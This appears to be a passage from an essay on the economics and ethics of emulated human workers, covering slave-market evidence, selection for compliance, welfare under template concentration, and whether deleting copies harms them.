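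*Slavery and Information* (2013) develops this argument and checks it against evidence from Rome and the Atlantic world. In both, slaves whose work was hard to monitor were more likely to be freed. Temin (2001), in *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire*, likewise argues that Roman owners freed slaves often enough to give the others a reason to cooperate. These owners seem to have rewarded cooperation in skilled work, which suggests they couldn't rely on finding people who would cooperate without a reward. But they could choose only from the slaves on sale, and an employer searching the whole world might have more success.

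Which explanation is right hardly matters for Rome, since work that needs care is usually also hard to monitor, but it matters a great deal for emulations. An owner with test copies would know much better what a worker could achieve. If he injured an instance by mistake, he could delete it and start another from the saved state, losing some of the day's work but not the training. Copying therefore removes much of Dari-Mattiacci's reason for rewards, but not Fenoaltea's, because frightened copies would still be careless.

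*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2009) models an employer who uses force to make refusing a job worse for the worker, so that she accepts terms she would otherwise reject. In this model, more force always produces more effort. That result at first seems to favour Caplan, but it doesn't answer Fenoaltea's objection, since more effort doesn't help much if the contracts are full of mistakes. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also conclude that coercion is socially inefficient, because force is an expensive way of taking something from workers.

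### What slave buyers paid for

Prices are better evidence than owners' opinions, because buyers had to decide how much each trait was worth to them. Bourne reports that skilled slaves sold for 40 to 55 per cent more than others. Runaways, thieves, drunks, idlers and slow learners sold for less. According to Hanson's review, buyers also paid more for slaves guaranteed not to fall sick or run away, and less when an owner had chosen to sell than when he had been forced to, presumably because they suspected a hidden fault. In Louisiana, a buyer could sue to cancel the sale of a slave who turned out to have a habit of escaping.

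Buyers therefore cared about at least one kind of compliance, which was not running away. Hanson found no data on docility itself and concludes that people choosing slaves didn't put much emphasis on it. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. Bourne's list of troublesome slaves mixes defiance with laziness and slow learning, and without a separate price for defiance we can't compare it with the premium for skill. Owners also didn't bear the whole cost of controlling a defiant slave. Southern states organised patrols of white citizens to keep order and catch fugitives, so the price of a rebellious slave probably didn't reflect all the trouble he caused. But an owner lost his whole investment when a slave escaped, while an owner of emulations would still have the template.

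The economic historian Bradley Hansen corrected several facts in Hanson's review. Hanson had put slaves at about 10 per cent of the population of the American South. Hansen gives 57 per cent for South Carolina and 25 per cent for Tennessee, and Bourne gives 32 per cent for the whole South in 1860. Hanson's broader point that no past society came close to enslaving all its workers is still true, but it is less reassuring than he made it sound, because slaves outnumbered free people in South Carolina and Mississippi.

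Hansen also disputes Hanson's claim that white men fathered only 1 to 2 per cent of slave children. When the interviewers were African American, as many as 10 per cent of former slaves said their father was white. Bourne reports that light-skinned women, often used as concubines, sold at a 5 per cent premium in New Orleans. Both points show that owners wanted other things from slaves besides output, so prices are a less direct measure of productivity than they may seem.

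The correction about credit bears most on whether force raised output. Hanson wondered why Southern owners hadn't turned their slaves into debtors who worked off their own price. He suggested that credit markets might have failed or, more plausibly, that full control was especially productive on plantations. Hansen replies that well-developed credit markets helped people buy slaves. If credit wasn't the obstacle, the productivity explanation becomes more likely, which supports Caplan on field work. But lending to a slave differs from lending to his buyer. According to Bourne, no Southern state let slaves make contracts, and by 1860 most had banned owners from freeing slaves within the state. The law may have prevented arrangements that would have suited both sides.

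Labour was also scarce in the antebellum South. Fenoaltea notes that owning people would be pointless if labour were so abundant that a worker produced only enough to live on. The slave economies are therefore a better guide to the first years of emulation, when wages would still be high, than to the subsistence economy that Hanson expects to follow.

### Docility and the five traits

Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and other distress). Hanson found researchers who group docility, which is not one of the five, with "submissive, dependent, pliant" under passivity. Passivity is most strongly associated with neuroticism, and passive people also tend to be agreeable and less open to new ideas.

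An employer who picked people only for docility would therefore get many who obeyed out of anxiety. According to Hanson, agreeableness is the only part of docility that should help in most present-day occupations. Neuroticism lowers output, and openness matters more in some kinds of work than in others. If Fenoaltea is right that anxiety makes people careless, a nervous, submissive lawyer might have the same problem as a threatened one.

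The link with agreeableness is not clearly an advantage either. In Gensowski's study, agreeable men earned less, though perhaps only because they asked for less, while conscientious men earned more. Hanson doesn't connect passivity with conscientiousness, which might provide much of what an owner wants from docility. A conscientious lawyer checks her contracts when nobody is watching, so she needs less supervision. Unlike a docile lawyer, she might also object to an instruction she thought was wrong, but on a long contract her objection could save her employer a great deal of money.

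These are tendencies, however, and an employer with billions of candidates could look for exceptions. Suppose docility and neuroticism have a correlation of 0.5. Among people two standard deviations above the mean in docility, about one in eight, or millions of people, would still be calmer than average. The correlation would be a serious problem only for an employer who picked docile people at random instead of also testing them for calmness.

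### Choosing on two traits

Hanson accepts that employers value docility, but he thinks they value other things more. Even so, emulated workers could be much more docile than people are now, because with eight billion candidates, employers could look for people who have those other qualities and are also very docile.

Suppose ability and compliance are unrelated and each follows a bell curve. Employers measure both in standard deviations from the mean and rank people by ability plus *w* times compliance, where *w* is the weight they give compliance. This score also follows a bell curve, and the top scorer among eight billion people will on average score about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. That person's ability will average 6.4/√(1 + *w*²), and their compliance *w* times that.

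If ability and compliance have equal weight, she is about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean on both. If compliance has a fifth of the weight of ability, she is 6.3 standard deviations above the mean in ability and still about 1.3 above it in compliance, which makes her more compliant than nine people in ten.

The earlier estimate of the best worker's lead used a spread of productivity in which one standard deviation of ability raises output by about 26 per cent. With that spread, a weight of one fifth means that one standard deviation of compliance is worth a little under five per cent of output to the employer, perhaps because it saves that much on supervision.

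| Value of one standard deviation of compliance | Weight | Ability of the person chosen | Compliance of the person chosen | Share of people less compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6.4 | 0 | 50% |
| 1% of output | 0.04 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 61% |
| 4.7% of output | 0.2 | 6.3 | 1.3 | 90% |
| 10% of output | 0.41 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 99.3% |
| 26% of output | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 99.9997% |

An employer today with the same preferences and ten applicants would hire someone only about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean in compliance, who would hardly stand out from ordinary people. The same mild preference has four times the effect when the employer can search the whole world. Even so, the person chosen at a weight of one fifth produces only about three per cent less than the most able person alive.

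Even if employers care mainly about ability, a small premium on compliance is enough to produce a markedly compliant workforce, though not the humble workaholics Caplan describes. The person chosen would be as extreme in compliance as in ability only if one standard deviation of compliance were worth 26 per cent of output. That seems a lot to save on supervision when a worker's entire pay barely covers her running costs.

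These figures are also averages. At a weight of one fifth, about one person in ten chosen this way would be less compliant than the average human. If a thousand occupations each needed a different kind of ability, copies of such people might fill about a hundred of them. An economy with a thousand occupations would reliably be more compliant than ours, but one that copied a single person for everything might not be.

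### When the result changes

The calculation is most sensitive to the assumption that ability and compliance are unrelated. If their correlation is *r*, the average compliance of the person chosen becomes 6.4(*w* + *r*)/√(1 + *w*² + 2*wr*). At a weight of one fifth, she is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in compliance if the correlation is +0.2, but only 0.6 above if it is −0.1. At −0.2 she is at the mean, because the premium offsets the correlation, which would otherwise put her 1.3 below. At −0.3 she is 0.7 below the mean even with the premium, so employers who liked compliance would still end up with unusually independent workers.

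Correlations of this size could plausibly be positive or negative. As an invented example, suppose docility has a correlation of 0.4 with neuroticism and 0.2 with agreeableness, that those two traits are uncorrelated, and that docility affects output only through them. If neuroticism has a correlation of −0.15 with output and agreeableness has one of +0.1, docility's correlation with output is −0.04. That would reduce the chosen person's compliance from 1.3 to about 1.0. It could fall much further if docility also made people less likely to take the initiative, as Hanson believes.

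The number of candidates matters less. With the same weights, the best of a million people would be about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean in compliance, the best of a thousand about 0.6, and the best of 30 about 0.4. Early employers, with fewer scanned people to choose from, would therefore get somewhat less compliant workers than later ones, unless the scanning volunteers were already unusual.

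Thick tails can raise or lower the compliance of the person chosen, depending on which trait has them. When ability follows a bell curve, the gap between the ablest people is small, so a little extra compliance can easily decide which of them is chosen. If ability had the same standard deviation but its distribution fell off exponentially on both sides of the mean, the ablest person would usually be so far ahead that a small difference in compliance wouldn't matter. The person chosen would then be only about 0.3 above the mean in compliance, however many candidates there were. If compliance had the thick tails and ability followed the bell curve, she would be about 3 above the mean. Hanson thinks real distributions of productivity probably do have thicker tails than the bell curve, and if he is right, the calculation overstates how compliant emulated workers would be.

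### Why ordinary correlations may not reach the extreme

Even a precise correlation between compliance and output would mostly reflect workers of near-average compliance, because it would come from studies of ordinary people. A sample of 10,000 workers would include about 13 who were more than three standard deviations above the mean in compliance, and most likely nobody who was more than 4.5 above it, since only about one person in 330,000 is.

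There are good reasons to expect a different effect when compliance is extreme. A lawyer who is slightly more compliant than her colleagues follows the firm's house style without wasting time arguing about it. An extremely compliant lawyer might also agree when the other side asks her to remove a clause that protects her client.

Suppose the benefit of extra compliance starts at the same rate as in the calculation above but shrinks steadily, and that beyond 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, more compliance does harm. In a representative sample, the correlation between compliance and its benefits would be almost the same as if the benefit never shrank, because the curve falls below the straight line equally on both sides of the mean. Readers of a study that reported only the correlation couldn't tell the two cases apart. But the person chosen from eight billion would be about 0.8 standard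 deviations above the mean in compliance instead of 1.3, and an employer who relied on the correlation alone might choose someone so compliant that she was worse at the job.

Hanson avoids this problem by pointing to the most productive people he knows, and he has asked Caplan to name highly productive workers who are robot-like. Highly productive workers are the right people to examine, but an economist's acquaintances are a small and unusual sample that probably includes more academics than bookkeepers.

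### Which jobs suit which workers

Caplan's view fits work that is easy to specify and check, where the employer mainly needs steady output. Hanson's fits work in which the employer depends on someone to notice what the instructions left out. In the firm with a thousand lawyers, the nine hundred spurs might fill in standard leases while the hundred long-lived lawyers negotiated with clients and decided which leases to use. The firm could copy the spurs from someone very compliant and the negotiators from someone argumentative.

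Employers would partly determine how many jobs were of each kind. Hanson expects jobs to become more complex, which favours his view. But plantation owners made field work easier to control by dividing it into simple tasks, and an employer of spurs could divide office work in a similar way. If every spur spent an hour on one clause, the firm could compare each spur's result with those of a hundred others that had started from the same state. Shirking would then be much easier to detect, but the clause would need just as much care, so the employer would still want calm workers, whether they were docile or liked the job.

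Employers would choose compliant people for a given job if one standard deviation of extra compliance saved more on supervision than it lost in output. If the correlation between compliance and ability were −0.1, the loss would be about 2.3 per cent of output. Researchers could estimate both the saving and the loss by studying ordinary workers. They would have to measure docility separately from agreeableness and conscientiousness, and record how much of a manager's time each worker took up. They would also have to count what people produced instead of relying on supervisors' ratings, because a supervisor may think well of anyone who doesn't argue with him. About 1,500 workers in one trade would be enough to estimate the correlation to within about 0.05.

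The more informative study would compare the very best workers with their colleagues in jobs that require judgement. Even the best workers in those jobs would have to be easy to replace, since a star who is hard to replace may be difficult only because she can get away with it. If the best workers were more compliant than their colleagues, Caplan would be right about far more of the economy than routine work. If they were even modestly less compliant, employers who cared mainly about output would keep choosing people who argued with them.

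## How the welfare of billions comes to depend on a few dispositions

Employers who choose templates for output or compliance also determine how billions of workers will feel, mostly without meaning to. Copying only a few people makes average welfare much harder to predict, even if employers choose those people for reasons unrelated to welfare. If employers select for a trait that tends to accompany happiness or misery, the expected average changes too.

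### What concentration does to the average

Suppose ten billion instances are at work and the welfare of each depends only on its template. On the welfare scale, zero separates lives worth living from those that aren't. Welfare varies between templates with a standard deviation of σ, and employers ignore it when choosing templates. Using fewer templates then leaves the expected average welfare unchanged, but the actual average can end up further above or below it.

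If template *i* supplies a share *p*ᵢ of the workforce, the standard error of the average is σ/√*N*, where *N* = 1/Σ*p*ᵢ² is the effective number of templates. *N* equals the number of clans when they are all the same size, and is smaller when some are much larger than others.

If each instance has a different original, the standard error of average welfare is 0.00001σ. With 300 equal templates it is 0.058σ. If one template supplies half the workforce and 299 share the rest equally, the effective number of templates is only about 4, and the standard error rises to about 0.5σ. If the expected average is 0.5σ above zero and welfare follows a bell curve, the chance that the actual average falls below zero is negligible in the first two cases and about 16 per cent in the third.

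The same calculation works for the power laws Hanson uses to estimate clan sizes. The results below are for a million clans and the same expected average.

| Tail power α | Largest clan | Effective number of templates | Standard error | Chance that the average is below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05% | about 280,000 | 0.002σ | negligible |
| 1 | 7% | 126 | 0.09σ | about 1 in 100 million |
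| 0.7 | 34% | 7 | 0.38σ | 9% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2.5 | 0.63σ | 21% |

A few hundred clans of similar size would be enough to make the average predictable. The risk comes from a single very large clan. A legal limit of a million copies per original would reduce the standard error of that average to 0.01σ or less.

Concentration makes the number of miserable workers less predictable, but it doesn't change how many we should expect. With these figures, about 31 per cent of templates would have lives not worth living. If each of the ten billion workers had a different original, almost exactly 3.1 billion would have such lives. If one clan held half the jobs, the expected number would still be 3.1 billion, but the actual number would be about 6.5 billion if the clan's template was among the unhappy ones and about 1.5 billion if not.

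### How much depends on the template

This model's most important omission is how firms treat the workers. One firm might give copies of the lawyer time to rest and see friends, while another threatens them with pain. When treatment varies from instance to instance, its effects mostly cancel out over billions of workers, and their overall welfare depends less on the template.

Studies of ordinary people give a rough idea of how similar the copies' welfare would be. *Predicting Psychological and Subjective Well-Being From Personality* (Anglim, Horwood and colleagues, 2020) cites a large study of Norwegian twins in which life satisfaction correlated at 0.31 between identical twins and 0.15 between fraternal twins. It also cites a panel study in which people's life satisfaction correlated at nearly 0.8 with their own answers eight years earlier. Copies of one person would share more than identical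 twins do, because they would have the same memories and habits. But their circumstances might differ more than one person's usually do over eight years.

Suppose one clan holds half the jobs, the template accounts for 31 per cent of the variance in welfare, and expected average welfare is half a standard deviation of total welfare above zero. The chance that average welfare is negative is then about 4 per cent. It rises to about 13 per cent if the template accounts for 80 per cent of the variance.

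Some aspects of how workers are treated would affect all of them alike, so the effects wouldn't cancel out. For example, nobody knows whether the law would protect emulations. Suppose this uncertainty alone gives average welfare a standard deviation of 0.5σ. Even with ten billion different originals, there would be a 16 per cent chance of a negative average, and the dominant clan would raise that chance only to 24 per cent. Someone who worries about these workers may therefore have at least as much reason to campaign for decent laws as for a wider choice of templates.

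Employers also copy a person as she was at a particular moment. If the contract lawyer was starting to get a migraine when her firm saved the version it copies, 225,000 spurs a year would start work with it. But once somebody noticed, the firm could use a version saved on another morning and spare every later spur. Copying so many workers from one person makes such improvements easy, since whatever an employer learns about making one copy comfortable helps all of them.

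### What selection does to the average

If welfare correlates with some trait at *r*, a person chosen for being *k* standard deviations above the mean in that trait has an expected welfare *rk* standard deviations above the mean. An employer who gave ability and compliance equal weight would choose someone about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean in both. If compliance correlates with welfare at +0.2, selecting for it raises the chosen person's expected welfare by 0.9 standard deviations, and if the correlation is −0.2, selecting for it lowers their expected welfare by the same amount.

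Using more templates does not protect against this. If the average would otherwise have been 0.5σ above zero, a fall of 0.9σ puts it 0.4σ below. With 300 equal clans, all selected in the same way, the actual average would almost certainly be negative. If one clan held half the jobs, the average would have about a 21 per cent chance of staying positive, because that clan's template might happen to be unusually happy.

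Selection for ability could make up for the welfare lost by selecting for compliance. If ability had a correlation of +0.2 with welfare, the two effects would cancel for someone 4.5 standard deviations above average on both. An employer who gave compliance only a fifth of the weight given to ability would choose someone 6.3 standard deviations above average in ability and 1.3 above in compliance. Her ability would raise her expected welfare by about 1.3 standard deviations, and her compliance would lower it by about a quarter of one. Where employers care mainly about output, whether productive people are happier, as Hanson claims, therefore matters more than whether docile people are. These figures assume that linear relationships hold far beyond the range of people anyone has studied, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size.

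### Contented and fearful compliance

Evidence on docility and happiness is mostly indirect, because psychologists usually study broader traits. Anglim and colleagues combined 462 samples totaling 334,567 people. Life satisfaction correlated at −0.39 with neuroticism, 0.32 with extraversion, 0.27 with conscientiousness, 0.20 with agreeableness and 0.08 with openness. *Refining the relationship between personality and subjective well-being* (2008), an earlier meta-analysis, found almost the same pattern.

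Agreeableness is broader than compliance, so its figure can't be used for compliance alone. A standard questionnaire treats compliance as one of six parts of agreeableness, alongside trust, altruism, modesty and others, and a generous person may be happy for reasons unrelated to taking orders. Docility in Hanson's sense is also more closely associated with neuroticism than with agreeableness, and those two traits have opposite relations to happiness.

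Two lawyers who follow every instruction can differ widely in expected life satisfaction. If one is two standard deviations above the mean in agreeableness and one below it in neuroticism, adding the two correlations puts her expected life satisfaction about 0.8 standard deviations above average. If the other is average in agreeableness and two standard deviations above the mean in neuroticism, hers is about 0.8 below. Adding the correlations ignores the overlap between the traits, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller. An employer who recorded only whether the lawyers obeyed couldn't tell them apart, but a billion copies of one would have very different lives from a billion copies of the other.

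Sun (2016) divided each of the five traits into two narrower aspects and compared them with many measures of well-being in 706 Americans. Two aspects, enthusiasm and withdrawal, were strongly associated with a broad range of those measures. Withdrawal is the part of neuroticism that covers anxiety and discouragement, and one would expect it in a worker who obeys out of fear.

Being agreeable might not make a spur happier, as it seems to make people. In Anglim and colleagues' results, agreeableness correlated at 0.39 with good relationships, about twice its correlation with life satisfaction. If agreeable people are happier largely because they get on well with family and friends, a copy that works alone for a day and then ends has little chance to benefit. Neuroticism correlated at 0.56 with unpleasant feelings, which a spur would probably still have. Short lives might therefore remove more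 of the benefit of contented compliance than of the harm of fearful compliance.

Employers would have some reason to prefer the contented lawyer anyway if fear makes people careless, but not if anxious workers produce more, as Bostrom suggests they might.

The correlations are probably too high. Replication Index's *Personality and Subjective Well-Being* (2022) points out that some people rate themselves favourably on everything, which makes good traits and high life satisfaction appear together more often than they really do. This affects simple correlations in meta-analyses, so agreement between two meta-analyses doesn't remove the bias. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire states. That would be especially troublesome here because life satisfaction questionnaires include statements such as "I am satisfied with my life", and docile workers may be more likely to agree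 with them.

### Whether copies count separately

So far each instance has counted as one life. Some philosophers would dispute this for workers who start out identical. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences (Duplication) or share one (Unification), and defends Duplication.

Bostrom's main argument against Unification, the view that two brains in identical states share one experience, concerns pain. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, so suffering would be no reason to avoid making the copy. Bostrom finds this hard to believe. He adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere already. If Unification were also true, nothing anyone did could cause new pain or pleasure.

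Unification, the view that identical experiences count only once, would also make it hard to learn from observation in such a universe, where someone somewhere misreads a thermometer in every possible way. We can trust our own reading because correct readings are far more common than mistaken ones, but they wouldn't be more common if unification were true.

Bostrom found only one explicit defence of Unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, which a surgeon exchanges piece by piece until each has taken the other's place. If you were one of the brains, you would end up at the other end without there being any moment at which you moved, so Zuboff concludes that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about which person is where, and that throughout the operation there are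 two brains, each with an experience.

Bostrom's argument also affects how an employer should count workers run on backup hardware. Suppose a firm runs every digital lawyer on two machines to catch faults. If the machines work separately all day and compare results in the evening, his account implies twice as much experience as one machine would produce. If they merge their results after every elementary step, it implies only one stream of experience, because a single step is too simple to support any experience. He thinks intermediate cases can involve a fractional amount, such as 0.85 of an experience.

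Strict unification would make little difference to a workforce, because instances stop being identical as soon as they read different leases. But some people may feel that a thousand very similar days matter less than a thousand different ones. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2017) tests this with a thought experiment about 21-year-olds who are dying of a disease that has spared their brains. We could scan them and run their lives, unobserved, on isolated computers. We could run Alice's life many times or many different people's lives once each, and all the lives would be equally good.

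Kent finds it hard to escape the intuition that a billion identical lives for Alice are worth less than a billion different lives. He calls this "replication inferiority", and calls the stronger view that repeating her life adds nothing "replication futility". He then imagines two copies whose lives are identical except that one sees a single point of its visual field in a slightly different shade. That difference could hardly double the value of the pair, so whatever we conclude about identical lives should also hold for nearly identical ones. Kent doesn't claim to know how similar the lives must be for this to apply.

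The answer could greatly change the earlier calculations. If each clan counted only once, whatever its size, ten billion workers from 300 clans would have the moral weight of 300 lives, and the clan that holds half the jobs would count no more than any other. The standard error of the average would return to 0.058σ. On a middle view, a clan might count for the square root of its size, which would give the ten billion workers the weight of about 1.3 million lives.

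This discount is much less plausible for bad lives. If five billion nearly identical workers were in misery, few people would say their misery mattered only about as much as one worker's. Kent's example contains only good lives, and there are other ways to explain our reaction to it. We may value variety for its own sake, and Kent mentions that it seems unfair to give Alice a billion lives and everyone else none. Both explanations are compatible with counting each copy's pain and pleasure in full, so it seems best to count every instance and treat variety as a separate good.

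### How different moral views judge a contented workforce

If employers did end up with contented templates, subsistence wages and rapid copying could look good on a total view, even if each worker was only slightly glad to be alive. On this view, which adds up everyone's welfare, creating more lives is better whenever they are worth living. A population of 100 billion workers with a welfare of 0.2 each would be better than ten billion with a welfare of 1 each, because the total would be 20 billion rather than ten billion.

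An average view would prefer the ten billion. It might also object to adding workers whose lives were quite good. If 100 billion emulations with an average welfare of 2 joined eight billion humans with an average of 5, the overall average would fall to about 2.2, even if nobody became worse off.

Suffering-focused views give most or all of their weight to preventing misery, so the workers' contentment would count for little or nothing in itself. If one in a thousand of those 100 billion emulations were miserable, that would be 100 million miserable workers, and on such a view it might be better to have no emulations at all. But if there were going to be a workforce, some templates would be much better than others. Suppose an even-tempered worker's mood averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and an exuberant worker's averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The exuberant worker is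 happier on average but spends about 9 per cent of her time below zero, against less than 1 per cent for the other. The exuberant worker would be the better choice on total and average views, and the even-tempered one on a strongly suffering-focused view.

The two choices require different tests. In Anglim and colleagues' results, extraversion correlated at 0.44 with pleasant feelings but only −0.21 with unpleasant ones. Neuroticism best predicted unpleasant feelings, so anyone mainly concerned with misery should look first for people low in neuroticism.

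Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe some further views in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. A strict person-affecting view holds that we have duties only to people who already exist, and so no reason to create contented workers. An asymmetric version adds that we have strong reasons not to create lives worse than nothing. Some asymmetric views also require the total welfare of the future to stay above zero, which may mean creating enough happy lives to offset the bad ones. People who hold such a view should worry about a dominant clan even if its expected welfare is the same as everyone else's, because of the 16 per cent chance that the total is negative.

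How well the workers fare also depends on what counts as welfare. If welfare is pleasant experience, a cheerful clerk does well whatever she spends her day on. If it is getting what one wants, workers with modest wishes need very little to do well. Shulman and Bostrom give the extreme example of a mind that wants only for a particular red button to be pressed at least once. On theories that list goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, a clerk who had none of these would fare worse, even if she didn't miss them.

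### The case for choosing happy templates

Whoever decides which people to copy could do a great deal of good for very little money by choosing happy ones. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could be much better than humans at turning resources into well-being. They could live in virtual surroundings, free of disease and bad weather, and run fast enough to experience many years in one calendar year. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, each unit of energy would support 120 times as much life.

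They also expect designers to improve the balance of pleasure and pain. Pain evolved to be intense because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having offspring, whereas no single meal matters nearly as much. Boredom and tolerance also dull most pleasures. A designer might remove these limits, but an employer who can only copy people has to look for people whose limits are already weak.

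Even that could help a lot. Suppose happiness is unrelated to ability and employers give it a fifth of the weight. The two-trait calculation then applies to happiness instead of compliance, and the person chosen is about 1.3σ happier than average and about three per cent less productive than the best worker alive. With one clan holding half the jobs, the chance of a negative average would fall from 16 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. If employers' measure of happiness had a correlation of only 0.7 with the truth, the chance would still fall to about 0.3 per cent.

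Concentration would make the policy easier to carry out, because a regulator could closely examine a few hundred templates but not ten billion people. If 600 clans were about equally good at their jobs and the regulator excluded the less happy half, average welfare would rise by about 0.8σ with almost no loss of output, provided the measurements were accurate.

Where happiness reduced output, competition would be a serious obstacle. At subsistence wages, an employer who gave up three per cent of output for the sake of happiness would lose out to rivals who didn't, unless the law applied the same rule to everyone or happy workers were productive enough to make up the loss.

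Employers might also use happy templates as a substitute for decent treatment. If a lawyer starts out 1.3 standard deviations happier than average, her employer could cut her rest and comforts until she was no happier than average, and keep the savings. A regulator would have to check how workers fared on the job as well as how they scored before copying. It would also need evidence besides the workers' own answers, since employers would have a strong incentive to choose people who always said they were fine.

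Another worry is that billions of workers who gain a lot of welfare from few resources would have a strong claim to everyone else's resources. A universal basic income, for example, might run out of money if fast-copying digital minds were entitled to it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. They think this would be almost as good for digital minds as having everything, and could still leave humans far richer than now because the economy would be much larger.

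An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper seems to confuse individual claims with collective ones. The paper defines its beneficiaries as individuals who gain more from resources than any human could, but then lists their large numbers among the reasons they would qualify. A billion contented copies of a lawyer may together have a very large claim, but that doesn't give any one of them a stronger claim than a human with the same needs.

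Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether it is wrong to shape what new minds want so that they will agree to an arrangement. They compare this with genetically engineering children to have particular dispositions, and suggest two differences. Programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no neutral option. And a designed mind might be free of the hidden desires that could make an engineered child miserable. The first difference applies fairly well to templates, since employers have to copy somebody, but the second doesn't. A scanned lawyer would have all of a human being's mixed feelings, and the tests that showed she was cheerful might have missed some of them.

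## What tolerance of deletion shows about a worker's welfare

If a regulator asked the firm's nine hundred spurs at five o'clock whether they minded being deleted at six, perhaps none would complain. Competition would favour such workers, as Hanson argues, because they make more kinds of work profitable. But "they don't mind" could mean that the spurs don't object to deletion, that the prospect doesn't distress them, or that deletion doesn't harm them. Anyone concerned with the spurs' welfare needs to know about distress and harm, but an employer mostly learns about objections.

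### Objection, distress and harm

A worker can dread deletion and say nothing. She may think complaining is useless, fear punishment, or be someone who never makes a fuss. Another may complain loudly to get better terms for her clan, even about something that hardly troubles her.

Whether deletion can harm a worker who feels no distress depends on what makes a life go well. Suppose a spur is calm five minutes before her deletion, and would have a thousand pleasant days if the firm kept her running. On a hedonist view, which counts only pleasant and unpleasant experience, her calm makes her last few minutes better, but deletion still deprives her of the thousand days. On the same view, if those days would have been mostly miserable, deletion would be good for her even if she dreaded it.

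Epicurus was a hedonist who thought death harms nobody, because the dead feel nothing. Thomas Nagel's essay "Death" (1970) gives the usual answer, that death is bad because it deprives people of good things they would otherwise have had. Nagel adds that people can suffer a misfortune without minding it. He imagines an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. The man has no complaints, but most of us would say something terrible has happened to him.

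Nagel's view works with any theory of welfare, since it only requires comparing the life someone had with the life she would have had. The result depends on which alternative we use. Suppose a spur's day is worth 1 to her, and retiring afterwards on slower hardware would have been worth a further 5. She is then better off by 1 than if she had never existed, but worse off by 5 than if she had retired. An employer who defends deletion by pointing out that she enjoyed her day hasn't answered the complaint that she lost her retirement.

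Tolerance matters most on desire theories, which say that people do well when they get what they want. Deletion frustrates none of a spur's desires if she wants nothing that requires her to exist tomorrow, but a copied lawyer would rarely be like that. Bernard Williams (1973) distinguished desires people have only on condition that they will be alive, such as for a decent dinner, from "categorical" desires, such as to finish a book, which give them a reason to go on living. A spur starts the day with all the lawyer's categorical desires. She might be calm about deletion and still badly want to see her daughter graduate. Another instance could go in her place, which would be enough if she only wants her daughter to have a mother in the audience, but not if she wants to be there herself.

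Objective-list theories count things such as friendship as good for people whether or not they want them. On these theories, deletion deprives a spur of the friendships she would have formed, even if she has no interest in a future. Her calm about deletion adds to her welfare only if peace of mind is also on the list.

On Jeff McMahan's account in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), a spur's short existence doesn't make deletion less bad for her. McMahan argues that death is less bad for someone with weak psychological ties to her own future, which would explain why a newborn loses less by dying than a twenty-year-old does. A spur who has existed only since the morning still has decades of memories and plans, and her ties to the person she would be tomorrow are as strong as anyone's.

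### Survival through other copies

Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that it may not matter whether a particular instance survives. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body. Two people wake up with his memories and character. He can't be identical to both, and there is no reason to pick one, so Parfit concludes that he is neither. Yet he would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and a second success can hardly be as bad as death. Parfit infers that what matters in survival is that at least one person continues his memories, intentions and character, whether or not that person is identical to him.

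Another of Parfit's cases closely resembles a spur's. A machine scans him on Earth and builds a replica on Mars, but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. The replica will have no memory of those days. Parfit argues that this is about as good as ordinary survival. He compares it to taking a sleeping pill that leaves a person awake for an hour but unable to remember the second half of it afterwards. Few people would think that taking such a pill is like dying. Hanson's comparison of a deleted copy to a forgotten party relies on the same intuition.

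If Parfit is right, deleting a spur in the evening does her little harm, whether or not she minds. If she dreaded it, her fear would be out of proportion to the harm. His argument is therefore a reason to worry less about deletion, but not a reason to treat a worker's tolerance of it as evidence about her welfare.

The argument becomes weaker as an instance grows apart from the copies that outlive her. Suppose, for illustration, that people lose half of what connects them to their earlier selves every ten years. After one day, a spur would still share 99.98 per cent of those connections with her starting state. After twenty years, one of the hundred long-lived lawyers would share only a quarter, so if the firm deleted her and started a fresh copy, most of what she had become would be lost. A single event can also matter more than its length suggests. A spur might make a close friend at lunch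 or decide to leave her husband, and no other instance would know that this had happened.

Parfit's reply also holds only if somebody continues after the deletion. If the firm replaced this template with a better one, the last spurs would leave behind only a stored file, and nobody would continue unless someone ran it.

Other copies don't replace everything a spur loses. If she would have had a thousand pleasant days in retirement, those days are lost even if her clan survives. The firm might use the freed hardware to run somebody equally happy, which would restore the total amount of happiness. But that defence would work just as well if the replacement were a stranger, and few people would agree to be killed so that an equally happy stranger could replace them.

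### Hens selected for crowded cages

Nobody has bred people to accept deletion, but breeders have selected animals for coping with conditions that used to harm or frighten them. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996) describes one such experiment, which William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, began in 1982. He housed each family of White Leghorn hens together in a crowded cage, then bred from the whole family or rejected all of it. He kept an unselected line in single cages for comparison. Annual mortality in the selected line fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth.

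Many caged hens die because other hens peck them. Breeders usually selected for production alone, which can favour a hen that lays well at her cagemates' expense. According to the USDA Agricultural Research Service, more than 20 years of selection in one commercial line significantly increased egg production, but deaths from aggression and cannibalism among birds with untrimmed beaks rose about tenfold. Under Muir's method, aggressive hens reduced their family's chance of being selected for breeding.

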